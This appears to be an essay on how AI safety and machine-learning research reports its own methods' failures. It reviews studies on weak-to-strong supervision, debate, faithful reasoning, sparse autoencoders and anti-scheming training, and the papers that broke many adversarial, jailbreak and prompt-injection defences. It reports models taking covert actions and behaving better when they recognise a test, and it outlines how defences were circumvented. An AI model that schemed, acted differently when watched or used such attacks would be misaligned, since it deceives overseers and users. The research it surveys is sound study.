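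Such a test would be cheap, since Leysen and colleagues' reviews cost an average of 5.8 cents each. At that price, it would cost about $310 to have six AI reviewers each review three versions of 150 papers twice. Researchers could afford to also vary how serious the failure is and whether it appears in the abstract or near the end.

The results would apply only to a model reviewing alone. Most of the ICML reviewers who reported using AI said they used it to polish their text or understand the paper, and a person who reads a model's summary may not adopt its emphasis. NeurIPS's experiment logs everything that participating reviewers ask the model and everything it answers. Researchers could use those logs to measure how often reviewers ask about a paper's weaknesses, and how often the model answers with one the authors had already admitted.

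## Safety papers that reported their own failures, and what became of them

Nobody has yet tested how admitting a failure affects a safety paper's reviews, so the closest evidence comes from papers that reported one. Seven such studies, all published since 2024, range from one presented as a prominent talk at ICML to others posted on research forums.

These seven studies are a poor guide to how often conferences accept papers that report their own method's failures, because accepted papers are much easier to hear about than rejected ones. Suppose conferences accept only 20% of such papers, and an accepted paper is five times as likely as a rejected one to become widely known. Then 56% of the well-known cases would be acceptances, and anyone who collected them would think that candid papers did well. The seven studies also come mostly from established laboratories, whose failures attract attention,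 and none is a known rejection. No list can include failures that authors never disclosed. The cases can still show where authors put a failure, how they present it and whether a paper can be accepted despite it.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task in question. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an analogy to this problem at OpenAI, in which a weak model supervises a strong one. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. To find out how well the large model could have done with a perfect supervisor, they also trained it on correct answers, and called the result the ceiling. Their main measure is the share of the gap that the student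 recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 65% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | Effect of the best extra technique |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
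| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Better, especially for larger students |
| Reward modelling | Roughly 10%, almost never over 20% | An improvement of about 10–20% |

Reward modelling means learning to predict which of several chatbot answers people will prefer. Companies train their assistants to score well on reward models, so this task is the closest of the three to how alignment works in practice. Weak supervision also did worst on this task. Even if the improvement in the last row is in percentage points, most of the gap remained.

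The extra techniques also had mixed results. The one that did so well on language tasks, which rewards the student for keeping its confident answers when they contradict the labels, did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. Another technique, which trains a chain of progressively larger models, each supervising the next, helped with chess. In preliminary experiments, it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

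Burns and colleagues disclose all this, but give some of it more prominence. In the abstract they write that ordinary training on weak labels falls far short of the strong models' full capabilities, but they don't single out reward modelling, and their example is a success on language tasks. They report the poor reward-modelling result among the main findings in the introduction, adding that it stayed poor "even with our best methods". They put techniques that didn't help in an appendix, which they mention only briefly in the main text.

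ICML accepted Burns and colleagues' paper as an oral presentation, which only a small share of accepted papers receive. ICML's page for the talk doesn't include the reviews, so it doesn't show what the reviewers thought of the reward-modelling result. But ICML will evidently still select a paper for an oral when it reports a serious partial failure.

The failure in the abstract probably helped the paper. It was a failure of the baseline, ordinary training on weak labels, and Burns and colleagues took it as evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of aligning chatbots, may work poorly on superhuman models. That casts doubt on a method many people trust and makes the team's own research more necessary. The reward-modelling result did count against the team's techniques, but it appears alongside a jump from 25% to nearly 80% on another task.

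The paper had other advantages that few papers reporting their own failures share. OpenAI had publicised the work in December 2023, before ICML reviewed it, so the reviewers could easily have known who wrote it. Few other teams could have run the experiments, which covered models whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

### Debate with a weak judge

Another way to supervise a stronger system is to have two copies of it argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. OpenAI researchers proposed this method, called debate, in 2018, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than the truth. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it with language models as both debaters and judges in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong,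 and with letting the judge answer alone.

Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with a judge working alone, debate helped on tasks where the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

Debate is ultimately meant to help a human judge oversee a superhuman system, and that judge may have all the relevant documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. The method worked best when the judge lacked only access to a text, and it was unreliable in conditions closer to its intended use. Kenton and colleagues report these mixed results in their abstract, and NeurIPS accepted the paper for its 2024 main track.

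The researchers who tested debate took less risk than researchers who test a method they invented. Debate was an existing proposal, and a careful comparison of three ways of informing a judge is useful whichever works best. If debate had been their own new method, a reviewer might have treated "no better than the judge alone on several tasks" as a reason to reject the paper.

The more recent *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Three pairs of models exceeded that level, including Claude Opus 4.6 debating with Claude Opus 4.5 as judge, and all three improved on code, logic and mathematics. Some of the judges that didn't benefit summarised the critic's reasoning instead of engaging with it. The researchers published this as a forum post and introduced it as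 positive evidence for debate. The same findings would support a more negative title, since debate is meant to help weak judges and it failed with the weakest ones.

### Three attempts to make reasoning faithful

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought would be convenient to monitor if it faithfully reflected how the model reached its answer, but earlier studies had found that it often doesn't. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) tried three ways to make it more faithful, and none worked consistently.

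They measured faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short after each step and asking the model for its answer. The score is high if the probability the model gives its final answer rises as the steps accumulate, and low if that probability was already high before any reasoning, because the steps then can't have contributed much. In one example, two models add up the first five prime numbers and get 28. GPT-4 gave that answer a probability of 97% before any reasoning, so its explanation scored 0.00. The much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed the steps, and its explanation scored 0.92.

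The first approach was to put examples of faithful reasoning in the prompt. This raised faithfulness in almost every comparison with plain questioning, but often lowered accuracy. The second was to train the models further on such examples. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this made the reasoning more faithful but lowered accuracy by about 20%. On the other two datasets, some versions of the training helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Llama did worse than when it was trained only on questions and answers.

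The third approach changed the activity of attention heads, which are small components of the network. The team looked for heads whose activity predicted whether the reasoning would be faithful, and pushed that activity in the faithful direction while the model ran. They tried two, four or eight heads, each at three strengths. None of these nine settings improved both accuracy and faithfulness on both of the datasets they highlight, and the best heads and strengths differed between datasets.

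Ley and colleagues report these failures in the abstract, introduction, results and conclusion, and the title hints at them. They present the three failed ideas mainly as evidence that the problem is inherently difficult. This makes the paper more interesting, but such a claim needs strong evidence. Nine settings of one technique on a model with eight billion parameters can't show that the technique is hopeless, and the team couldn't test further training on GPT-4 because of errors in OpenAI's service.

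The faithfulness measure gives a low score to a model that knows the answer immediately, however honestly the model then explains the calculation. Ley and colleagues point out that GPT-4's low score on TruthfulQA follows partly from this definition. Their methods may have failed to raise the score because the models didn't need to reason about many of the questions. A positive result on the same measure would have had the same weakness, but a reviewer might not have looked for it as hard.

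The team presented the work at an ICML 2024 workshop. That version, *On the Difficulty of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, has a slightly softer abstract than the longer preprint. It still reports the "limited success" of the three approaches but omits a sentence saying that the improvements were marginal and "failed to generalize". The paper doesn't appear to have been published in a conference's main track, though the team may never have submitted it to one.

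The OpenAI paper was an ICML oral in the same year that this one was an ICML workshop paper. But the OpenAI team had a striking success to report along with its failure, and it had far more computing power. Either advantage could explain the different outcomes without any penalty for candour.

### Failures that went to blogs and preprints

Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly gave up much of its research on sparse autoencoders. These tools break a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a concept people understand. The team had developed improved versions and released a large open collection of them in 2024. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* as an informal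 progress update on the Alignment Forum website and the team's blog.

The team tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. A simple linear probe on the model's raw activations did this almost perfectly. Probes that used the autoencoders' features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests, and training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then made this line of research a lower priority and said so in the title of its write-up. Other teams also tested sparse autoencoders, and some of those tests went through conference review.

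DeepMind let its researchers announce that sparse autoencoders, a method they had spent years on, were disappointing. Less than a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that the company was holding back unflattering results about its models. DeepMind may have allowed the announcement because sparse autoencoders weren't a commercial product.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published its follow-up to the OpenAI study as a blog post. Its researchers found weak-to-strong generalization across 21 language datasets with two openly available models. They then tried to improve on it by changing the training objective, having strong models supervise strong ones, and using several kinds of probe. They called the results "generally negative". Only one change, a version of the technique that rewards confident answers, showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

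Burns and colleagues also had techniques that didn't help, and reported them in an appendix to a successful paper. EleutherAI's researchers had no comparable success to report theirs alongside, since the main effect was already known. A failed variant can easily enter the refereed record as an appendix to something that works, but on its own it has to be interesting enough to justify a paper.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, released a more successful study as a preprint, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught models to read and reason about rules against covert action, such as lying to users or secretly breaking instructions. In tests unlike the training, the share of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model.

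Schoen and colleagues report in their abstract that the training didn't eliminate covert actions, and that further attacks on a model trained to have a hidden goal still brought out misbehaviour. They also found that models often recognised they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so they couldn't rule out that the training had partly taught the models to behave well during tests. This admission is much more damaging than the remaining 0.4% rate of covert actions, because it puts the whole improvement in doubt, and only the researchers themselves could investigate it thoroughly.

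| Work | Where the method fell short | Where readers first meet this | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Reward modelling | Introduction | ICML main track, oral |
| Kenton and colleagues | Judges with the same information as the debaters | Abstract | NeurIPS main track |
| Ley and colleagues | All three approaches | Title | ICML workshop |
| Smith and colleagues | Detecting harmful requests | Title | Forum and team blog |
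| EleutherAI | Most changes to the training | Opening summary | Laboratory blog |
| Schoen and colleagues | Remaining covert actions, awareness of tests | Abstract | Preprint |
| Elasky and colleagues | Judges below a level of ability | Opening summary | Forum |

The two main-track papers each reported a failure alongside a clear positive finding. The three studies that mainly reported the failure of their authors' own ideas appeared at a workshop and on two blogs. This pattern could arise because conferences penalise papers about failure, or because the researchers never submitted to a conference, which they had other reasons not to do.

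### Why researchers choose forums and blogs

Alignment researchers who discuss the question online complain first about speed. One of them reckons that conferences and journals take about four months to review a paper if all goes well, and by then the models it studies may be out of date. *Inference-Time-Compute* (2025), an early study of whether newer reasoning models explain themselves more faithfully, instead presented its first results as a "research note" to speed up further investigation. Four revised versions followed over the next six months. Its main finding was positive, so researchers with good results value speed too.

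The second complaint is that conference reviewers often know little about alignment and raise objections that distract from the main point. Some reviews are also careless. Many alignment researchers, especially independent ones, never learned to write the kind of paper that machine learning reviewers like, which takes doctoral students a year or two to learn. These researchers stop submitting after one or two bad experiences. Posting on a forum also brings their work directly to the people most likely to use it.

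These opinions come from a handful of people, but they are worth taking seriously because none is about failure. Slow and inexpert reviewing would also discourage researchers from submitting positive results, so a negative result on a blog is weak evidence that its authors feared reviewers would punish it.

Even a modest penalty from reviewers could produce a much larger shortage of papers that report failures, because writing a conference paper takes time and many authors would decide not to submit. Suppose, as an invented example, that turning a finished project into a conference paper takes six weeks, and that an acceptance is worth 20 weeks of work to its author. With a 35% chance of acceptance, submitting is worth seven weeks on average, so the author submits. If reporting a failure as the main result lowers the chance to 25%, submitting is worth only five weeks, and the author writes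 a blog post instead.

The choice also has drawbacks for readers. Peers on a forum may have checked the work, but they tend to share the author's assumptions. Outside criticism is unpleasant to receive and laborious to give, so a community that relies on volunteers will probably get too little of it. Failed experiments need that criticism at least as much as successful ones, because someone has to ask whether the method or the test was at fault.

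### A first attempt to count

Hand-picked cases can't show how common full reporting is in safety research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, has begun a more systematic count. Navaie preregistered a plan to draw a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers from four areas and have two people check each paper for five practices. So far Navaie has coded ten papers, without a second coder.

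| Practice | Papers out of ten | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0 | 0–28% |
| Explicit discussion of remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting of results | 1 | 2–40% |

The intervals are so wide that most of these figures mean little by themselves. Complete reporting, the practice closest to admitting that one's own method failed, could be very rare or fairly common. Navaie gives most weight to the finding that none of the ten papers had independent verification, arguing that even the upper limit of 28% shows the practice can't be common. That is roughly right, but if a quarter of all papers had independent verification, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time.

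The intervals also account only for chance, not for how the sample was chosen. Of the ten papers, four were on learning from human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. All four papers on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case results, and none of the other six did. The 40% in the table is therefore the share of the sample that came from those two areas, and a different mix of papers would have given a different figure. The split is still interesting because it suggests that researchers who study attacks may be more likely to report how systems fail than those who build training methods, though this sample is tiny.

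One difference is larger than chance would easily explain. Nine papers discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties, but only one reported its results completely. If papers were equally likely to do either, a gap at least this large would occur at most about 2% of the time. It fits the Limitations sections in language technology, where authors readily admit what they didn't test but seldom admit that a method did badly. However, Navaie deliberately set a standard for discussing uncertainty that any substantive limitations section could meet, and nobody has yet checked the coding. Much of the gap might come from judging complete reporting more strictly than discussion of uncertainty.

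Navaie also scored eight influential papers against a proposed code of conduct for safety research. Under one principle, authors should disclose conflicts of interest, maintain a way to correct errors, and report everything, including null and negative findings. All eight papers scored 0 out of 2 on this principle. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with Navaie on 83% of the scores.

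At least one of the eight papers reported measured failures of its own method, and NeurIPS accepted it. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that the training had not reduced bias and had made the model worse at some standard language tests. The zero presumably reflects the other parts of the principle, or a strict reading of what complete reporting requires. Navaie chose the papers for breadth and offers the exercise only as a test of whether the scoring works.

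The full sample would narrow the intervals. If three of 30 papers reported their results completely, the interval would shrink from 2–40% to about 4–26%. Counting complete reports still wouldn't show how many failures there were to report.

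## Papers that show another team's method failing

The attack researchers in Navaie's sample may have been more willing to report worst-case results because the method they break is usually someone else's. If conferences reward breaking another team's method more than breaking one's own, many flaws will stay hidden until a second team looks for them.

### What a week of attacking is worth

Suppose a team has built a safety filter and could spend another week trying to break it. Its paper has a 35% chance of acceptance if it reports no failure and 25% if it reports one, and the team has an even chance of finding a failure that week. If the team reports whatever it finds, the extra testing lowers its average chance of acceptance from 35% to 30%. A rival team with no paper could spend the same week attacking the filter and write a paper if the filter breaks. If reviewers accept 35% of such papers,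 the rival team's chance of getting a paper accepted rises from zero to 17.5%.

The numbers are invented, but whenever reviewers penalise a reported failure, spending an extra week on the harder test leaves authors worse off unless they get credit when their filter passes. In this example, reviewers would have to accept at least 45% of the papers whose filters passed for the authors to be no worse off.

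Critics can also wait until people trust a method, so that its failure is surprising enough to meet NeurIPS's Negative Results criteria. They can present their attack as a new technique that works, while the original authors lose credit. But a critic who fails to break a method has a negative result and may struggle to publish it, so published attacks probably make critics look more successful than they are.

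### Thirty-four defences

Adversarial robustness has the longest record of papers that show another team's method failing. Its classic problem is the adversarial example, an image that makes a classifier give the wrong answer after a change so small that a person would hardly notice it. Some researchers propose defences against these images, and others try to break those defences.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that ICLR had accepted that year. Each was presented, without mathematical proof, as able to resist an attacker who knew how it worked. Attackers usually find adversarial images by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the classifier's error. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness, so standard attacks failed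 even though adversarial images still existed. Athalye and colleagues worked around this and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. ICML published the paper and gave it a best paper award.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 13 defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which NeurIPS published in 2020. Their attacks weakened all 13 and reduced most to the accuracy of a baseline model.

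*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads to make it act against its user. The team used automated attacks and a competition with more than 500 participants. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

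| Re-test | Defences tested | Broken | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | 6 completely, 1 partly | ICML, best paper award |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | 13, at least partly | NeurIPS |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 | 12, most with over 90% attack success | USENIX Security |

Altogether, the critics at least partly broke 32 of 34 defences. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, and Nasr and colleagues picked well-known ones of several types, so neither set is a random sample. But Athalye and colleagues tested every ICLR 2018 defence that met their criteria, so they didn't break seven of nine by choosing easy targets.

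There is some evidence that machine learning conferences favor this kind of paper. ICML and NeurIPS published two of the three, and one won a major award. Nasr and colleagues published theirs at a security conference, where attack papers are common, so its acceptance is weak evidence of what machine learning reviewers favor. The evidence is also limited because nobody has counted the attack papers that conferences rejected.

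All three teams also tested many defences at once. Readers learn less from a paper that breaks a single obscure defence, especially now that most specialists expect new defences to fail. Critics who want a conference paper will tend to target famous methods or many methods at once, and may never check a particular prototype.

### What the original authors had tested

Most of the original teams had tested their defences against some kind of attack and reported good results. Athalye and colleagues examined each test. One team, whose defence randomly switches off parts of the network, had tried only an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. Another team's defence, which randomly resizes and pads images, had kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. They had dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack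 of that kind and reduced accuracy to zero. A third team had claimed 46% accuracy and ruled out a direct attack as too difficult, but Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9%.

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, whose defence was one of the two that held up, had attacked it properly and reported that it kept only 16% accuracy. A rival defence at the same conference reported over 70% against changes of the same size. Athalye and colleagues measured 15% for Na's method, so they had nothing to refute. ICLR had accepted Na's paper along with the papers that reported inflated numbers, so a weak number from a demanding test didn't rule out publication in at least this case.

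Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences whose authors tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet all 13 defences they examined failed. Many authors had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

Routine attack tests may not expose failures, even if they make reviewers suspicious of papers that report no results, because a team can run a weak test, pass it and report it truthfully. Suppose half of all filters would fail against a determined attacker and every team tests its filter, but the tests catch only one in five of the bad ones. Out of 100 filters, 10 fail the test and 90 pass, and 40 of those 90 are bad. A reviewer who reads that a filter passed should still put the chance that it is bad at 44%, not much below the 50% the reviewer started with.

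A team can test its own defence poorly without being dishonest, because attacking a defence well takes skill and the team may stop looking after a few failed attempts. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier critics were partly to blame, because they usually published only the attack that worked. Without seeing the failed attempts that led to it, readers couldn't learn how to find such an attack themselves. Tramèr and colleagues therefore wrote up their whole process for each defence, starting with their first guesses about its weaknesses. They also contacted every original team before submitting. One didn't reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

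Then the field moved to language models, and much of this progress disappeared. According to Nasr and colleagues, authors now mostly test their defences on fixed collections of old malicious prompts, or with general-purpose automated attacks that they don't adapt to the defence. For most of the 12 defences, the original papers reported near-zero attack success. One reported a rate of 2% on a standard benchmark, but the new attacks got through that defence 96% of the time. A filter that did better than most still let through 71% of the attacks.

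These rates are for attackers with a lot of computing power and patience, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attacks. They advise academics who propose a defence to spend some time trying to break it by hand, since its inventors are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. This is good advice for safety, but for a team that cares mainly about acceptance, that time is the extra week from the earlier example.

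### Two critiques of sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers have also had critical papers accepted, including two at ICML 2025 on sparse autoencoders, the tools that DeepMind's team found disappointing.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used two of Google's Gemma models to compare methods for steering a language model, for example by making it talk about a chosen topic, and for detecting whether a text contains a given concept. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt steered the models best, followed by further training. A simple comparison of average activations was among the best methods for detecting concepts. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive on either task. The index papers.cool lists the paper as an ICML Spotlight, a distinction above ordinary acceptance.

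Besides reporting poor results for a popular tool, Wu and colleagues presented the first large benchmark for such comparisons and a new method of their own, which did well on both tasks. Reviewers could have liked any of these, so the acceptance doesn't show whether they would have accepted a paper with the criticism alone.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) come much closer to reporting a failure of their own. They write in a forum post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that they "really wanted SAEs to win". The title of an earlier post had ended with "Absolutely something!", in answer to the question of what SAEs were good for. One member of the team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, also co-wrote DeepMind's negative report.

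The researchers collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline came from a newspaper's front page. They trained five kinds of ordinary probes on a model's raw activations, and other probes on the features from sparse autoencoders. To test whether the autoencoder probes improved results, they picked the best ordinary probe for each dataset, then added the autoencoder probes to the choices and picked again. They expected the autoencoders to help when good training data were scarce or otherwise difficult to learn from. Adding the autoencoder probes gave no advantage in any of the conditions they tried.

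In one experiment, the autoencoder probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when they could use every token in a text (a token is a word or part of one) and the ordinary probes could use only the last. The team then built an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, and the autoencoder probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. They say that good results repeatedly faded when they found a stronger method to compare against.

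The researchers could have written a more positive paper if they had stopped one comparison earlier, but they kept going, and ICML accepted the negative paper. This counts against the claim that conferences accept only papers about other people's failures. It fits better with the idea that the method being tested has to matter, since many researchers were using sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they worked.

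A paper could be accepted at a conference and still have little influence. Christopher Potts, a co-author of *AxBench*, wrote a satirical rap about the dispute and later annotated it. In the notes, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), Potts recalls that most negative evaluations of sparse autoencoders "carried little weight" until influential insiders began to criticise the method, after which opinion changed abruptly. Potts had a stake in one of the neglected evaluations, so the account isn't neutral. If it is right, insiders who admitted the problem on a blog changed more minds than critics who published conference papers, perhaps because readers reasonably trust people who argue against their own interest.

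The criticism may also have gone too far. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders come close to a standard fine-tuning method on the *AxBench* steering test if researchers use labelled examples to choose and name the features. They call this a partial rebuttal. Supporters have often valued sparse autoencoders because they need no labelled examples, so the *AxBench* criticism may still hold for the way people usually used them.

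### A proposal for a refutations track

Some critics think conferences treat such papers badly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR should set up a separate, equally prestigious track for papers that challenge earlier research. Authors could also use it to criticise their own past work.

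Reviewers make mistakes, sometimes about the papers they praise most. In 2022, ICML gave an Outstanding Paper award to a study that claimed a way of compressing datasets would protect privacy. Carlini and others replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative, and that a standard method beat it. Machine learning conferences have no editorial board that could attach a correction to such a paper, and they can't make its authors withdraw it. Better reviewing would help, but reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, while finding a deep flaw can take much longer.

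Critics are left with worse places to report their findings. One researcher discovered that a new training algorithm had looked good because its inventors had tuned the competing algorithm badly, but reported this only on Twitter because they believed the field wouldn't value a paper about it. Arguments on social media can turn personal, and the better-known researcher may win. Another critic published in the online journal *Distill*, and that critique has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

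The main tracks do accept some critiques, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argue that critiques are often harder to get accepted there, because many reviewers don't care about the paper being critiqued and a few have links to its authors. In a separate track with its own rules, reviewers could check whether the original authors had a chance to respond, and the conference could link the critique to the original paper. NeurIPS made a similar argument for a separate track when it created one for datasets and benchmarks, which main-track reviewers had tended to undervalue.

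They answer three objections. The first is that important refutations already get published. They reply that a healthy field needs regular discussion of errors, not just the few that become famous. The second is that the track would attract petty or hostile papers. They respond that the reviewing criteria require a critique to be rigorous and constructive and to address a central claim. The third is that refutations can also be wrong. They give the example of critics of one defence against adversarial images, who found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. The proposal would guard against such errors through strict review and a special role for the original authors.

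Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the case rests heavily on anecdotes. They don't know how many critiques the main tracks reject, or whether those tracks reject critiques more often than other papers of the same quality. The award for Athalye and colleagues is an anecdote against the case.

The track would also do little for a team whose new method doesn't work, because reviewers would judge a critique partly by its target's influence, and a new method has none yet. Letting authors refute their own published papers could even encourage them to hide flaws. A team that hid a flaw could earn one publication for the method and a second for exposing its flaw, while a team that reported the flaw at the start would earn at most one. A conference could reduce this problem by asking authors when they first knew about the flaw.

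NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 Position Paper Track and included it in a panel, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*. The main track's Negative Results type, which followed in 2026, partly overlaps with the proposal.

### The min-p dispute

Three of the researchers who proposed the new track wrote a critique of a real paper to show what the track might publish. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined a study of min-p, a rule for choosing a language model's next token from a list of probabilities. Min-p's inventors had claimed that it produced better and more varied text than older rules. Their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, which selected it for an oral presentation.

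Min-p's inventors had asked people to rate text from three rules, but their paper mentioned only two. It left out a third of the ratings, which were for the simplest of the older rules. The critics included these ratings and made 12 comparisons between min-p and the older rules. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but in only one after the critics corrected for the number of tests.

That result undermines the inventors' claim that min-p did better "across all settings", but it doesn't prove that min-p is useless. If there were no real differences, 12 tests at the 5% level would produce 0.6 false positives on average. Five significant results are more than chance would normally explain, although the tests used the same participants and weren't independent. The critics acknowledge that min-p may help when settings make the output very random, though all the rules do worse there.

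They also used about 6,000 GPU hours to compare the rules on school mathematics problems. With equal tuning, min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the other rules. In the inventors' tests with an AI judge, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as its main competitor.

Three of the four reviewers and the area chair praised min-p's popularity, citing the claim that 54,000 GitHub repositories used it, with 1.1 million stars from users. The critics added up the stars of the leading language-model repositories and got 453,000. The inventors had searched GitHub for "min-p", which also turns up unrelated results. They withdrew the figures, added the missing ratings to the final paper and ran a new study with human raters, which the critics say shows no advantage for min-p either.

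This is the account of critics who had a proposal to promote. Min-p isn't a safety method, but the case bears on how much authors risk by leaving out an awkward result. ICLR's reviewers apparently didn't notice the missing ratings. The critics found them because the inventors had made their data public, so authors who share less data would have been less likely to be caught. The paper remained an ICLR oral even after the corrections. If authors usually lose so little when an omission is exposed, the risk of exposure gives others only a weak reason to be candid.

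### Awards

Conferences sometimes give their highest honours to negative findings. Athalye and colleagues won an award, as did Agarwal and others for a 2021 NeurIPS paper showing that many apparent advances in deep reinforcement learning were unreliable. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results. A 2025 NeurIPS runner-up by Yue and others questioned whether this training gives language models new reasoning abilities. The trained models did better with one attempt at a problem, but with many attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. All three papers challenged something a large part of the field relied on, and none was mainly about a method its authors had just invented.

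NeurIPS (2026) chose four Best Papers and two runners-up in its main track. None is mainly a negative result, but two report limitations. One Best Paper points out that common ways of comparing neural networks can miss important differences, and offers a better way. A runner-up studies prediction methods that choose the shortest description of the data, and proves that a guarantee holds under one kind of approximation but can fail under another. Like *AxBench*, both papers present something that works alongside the limitation.

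Six papers are too few to show a preference. If one in ten award-worthy papers reported mainly negative findings, a set of six would contain none 53% of the time. The selection procedure is more informative. Of about 85 candidates, roughly 70 qualified through high review scores and 15 through nominations from area chairs. If reviewers disagreed about a paper reporting a failure, an area chair would therefore probably have to nominate it before the program chairs would consider it for an award.

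## Other places to publish a failure

Few teams with a failed method are contenders for an award, but most want a record that other researchers can find and some credit for the work. Several outlets between a main track and an online forum offer both, though each accepts only some kinds of failure.

### Two workshop series

A workshop is a small meeting attached to a conference, with its own organisers and reviewers and usually much lower standards for acceptance than the main track. Two workshop series specialise in negative results.

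The workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB) is one option. Its organisers want to promote "slow science" and open discussion of surprising and negative results, according to ICLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*. The 2026 workshop, held at ICLR on 27 April, was about the shortcomings of language models. ICLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (2026) lists about 36 papers.

In its 2026 call, ICBINB invited papers on alignment failures, such as safety tuning that doesn't work. A full paper can be up to four pages long and needs four elements: a precisely stated problem, a solution, evidence that the solution fell short, and an investigation of why. The call describes the solution as one from "prior literature", so the template suits a known method better than a new one. But ICBINB also welcomes promising ideas that didn't deliver the expected gains, and it accepts two-page "tiny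 papers" that need only describe a challenge and a negative outcome. The invented team could submit a tiny paper even though it couldn't explain why its training against weapons advice worked no better than the standard method.

ICBINB's *Reviewer guidelines* still list novelty and significance among the criteria, asking whether a paper offers new insights into negative results. Reviewers can also nominate papers for the Entropic Award, which recognizes surprise, and the Didactic Award, which recognizes clear explanation. Under the NeurIPS Negative Results type, by contrast, a failure must be surprising to be accepted.

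The other series is the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, which began in 2020 and scheduled its seventh edition for October 2026, alongside EMNLP in Budapest. It publishes papers of up to four pages. The organisers' first example of a good submission is advice based on something that didn't work, especially if many practitioners would think it reasonable to try and the authors can suggest why it failed. For 2026 they added two topics that come close to describing safety research: methods that still produce the behaviour they were optimised to avoid, and unforeseen consequences in AI agents.

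They also partly address resubmission bias. If another venue rejected a paper, its authors may send in the old reviews and their replies. The organisers can take these into account, but the new reviewers don't see them.

Both series are small. The preface to *The 5th Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* (2025) reports 25 submissions and 16 acceptances, or 64%. The ACL Anthology, which archives the field's papers, lists 118 items for the *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* from 2020 to 2025. That seems to include one introduction a year, which leaves about 112 papers over six years. By comparison, NeurIPS accepted 5,290 main-track papers in 2025.

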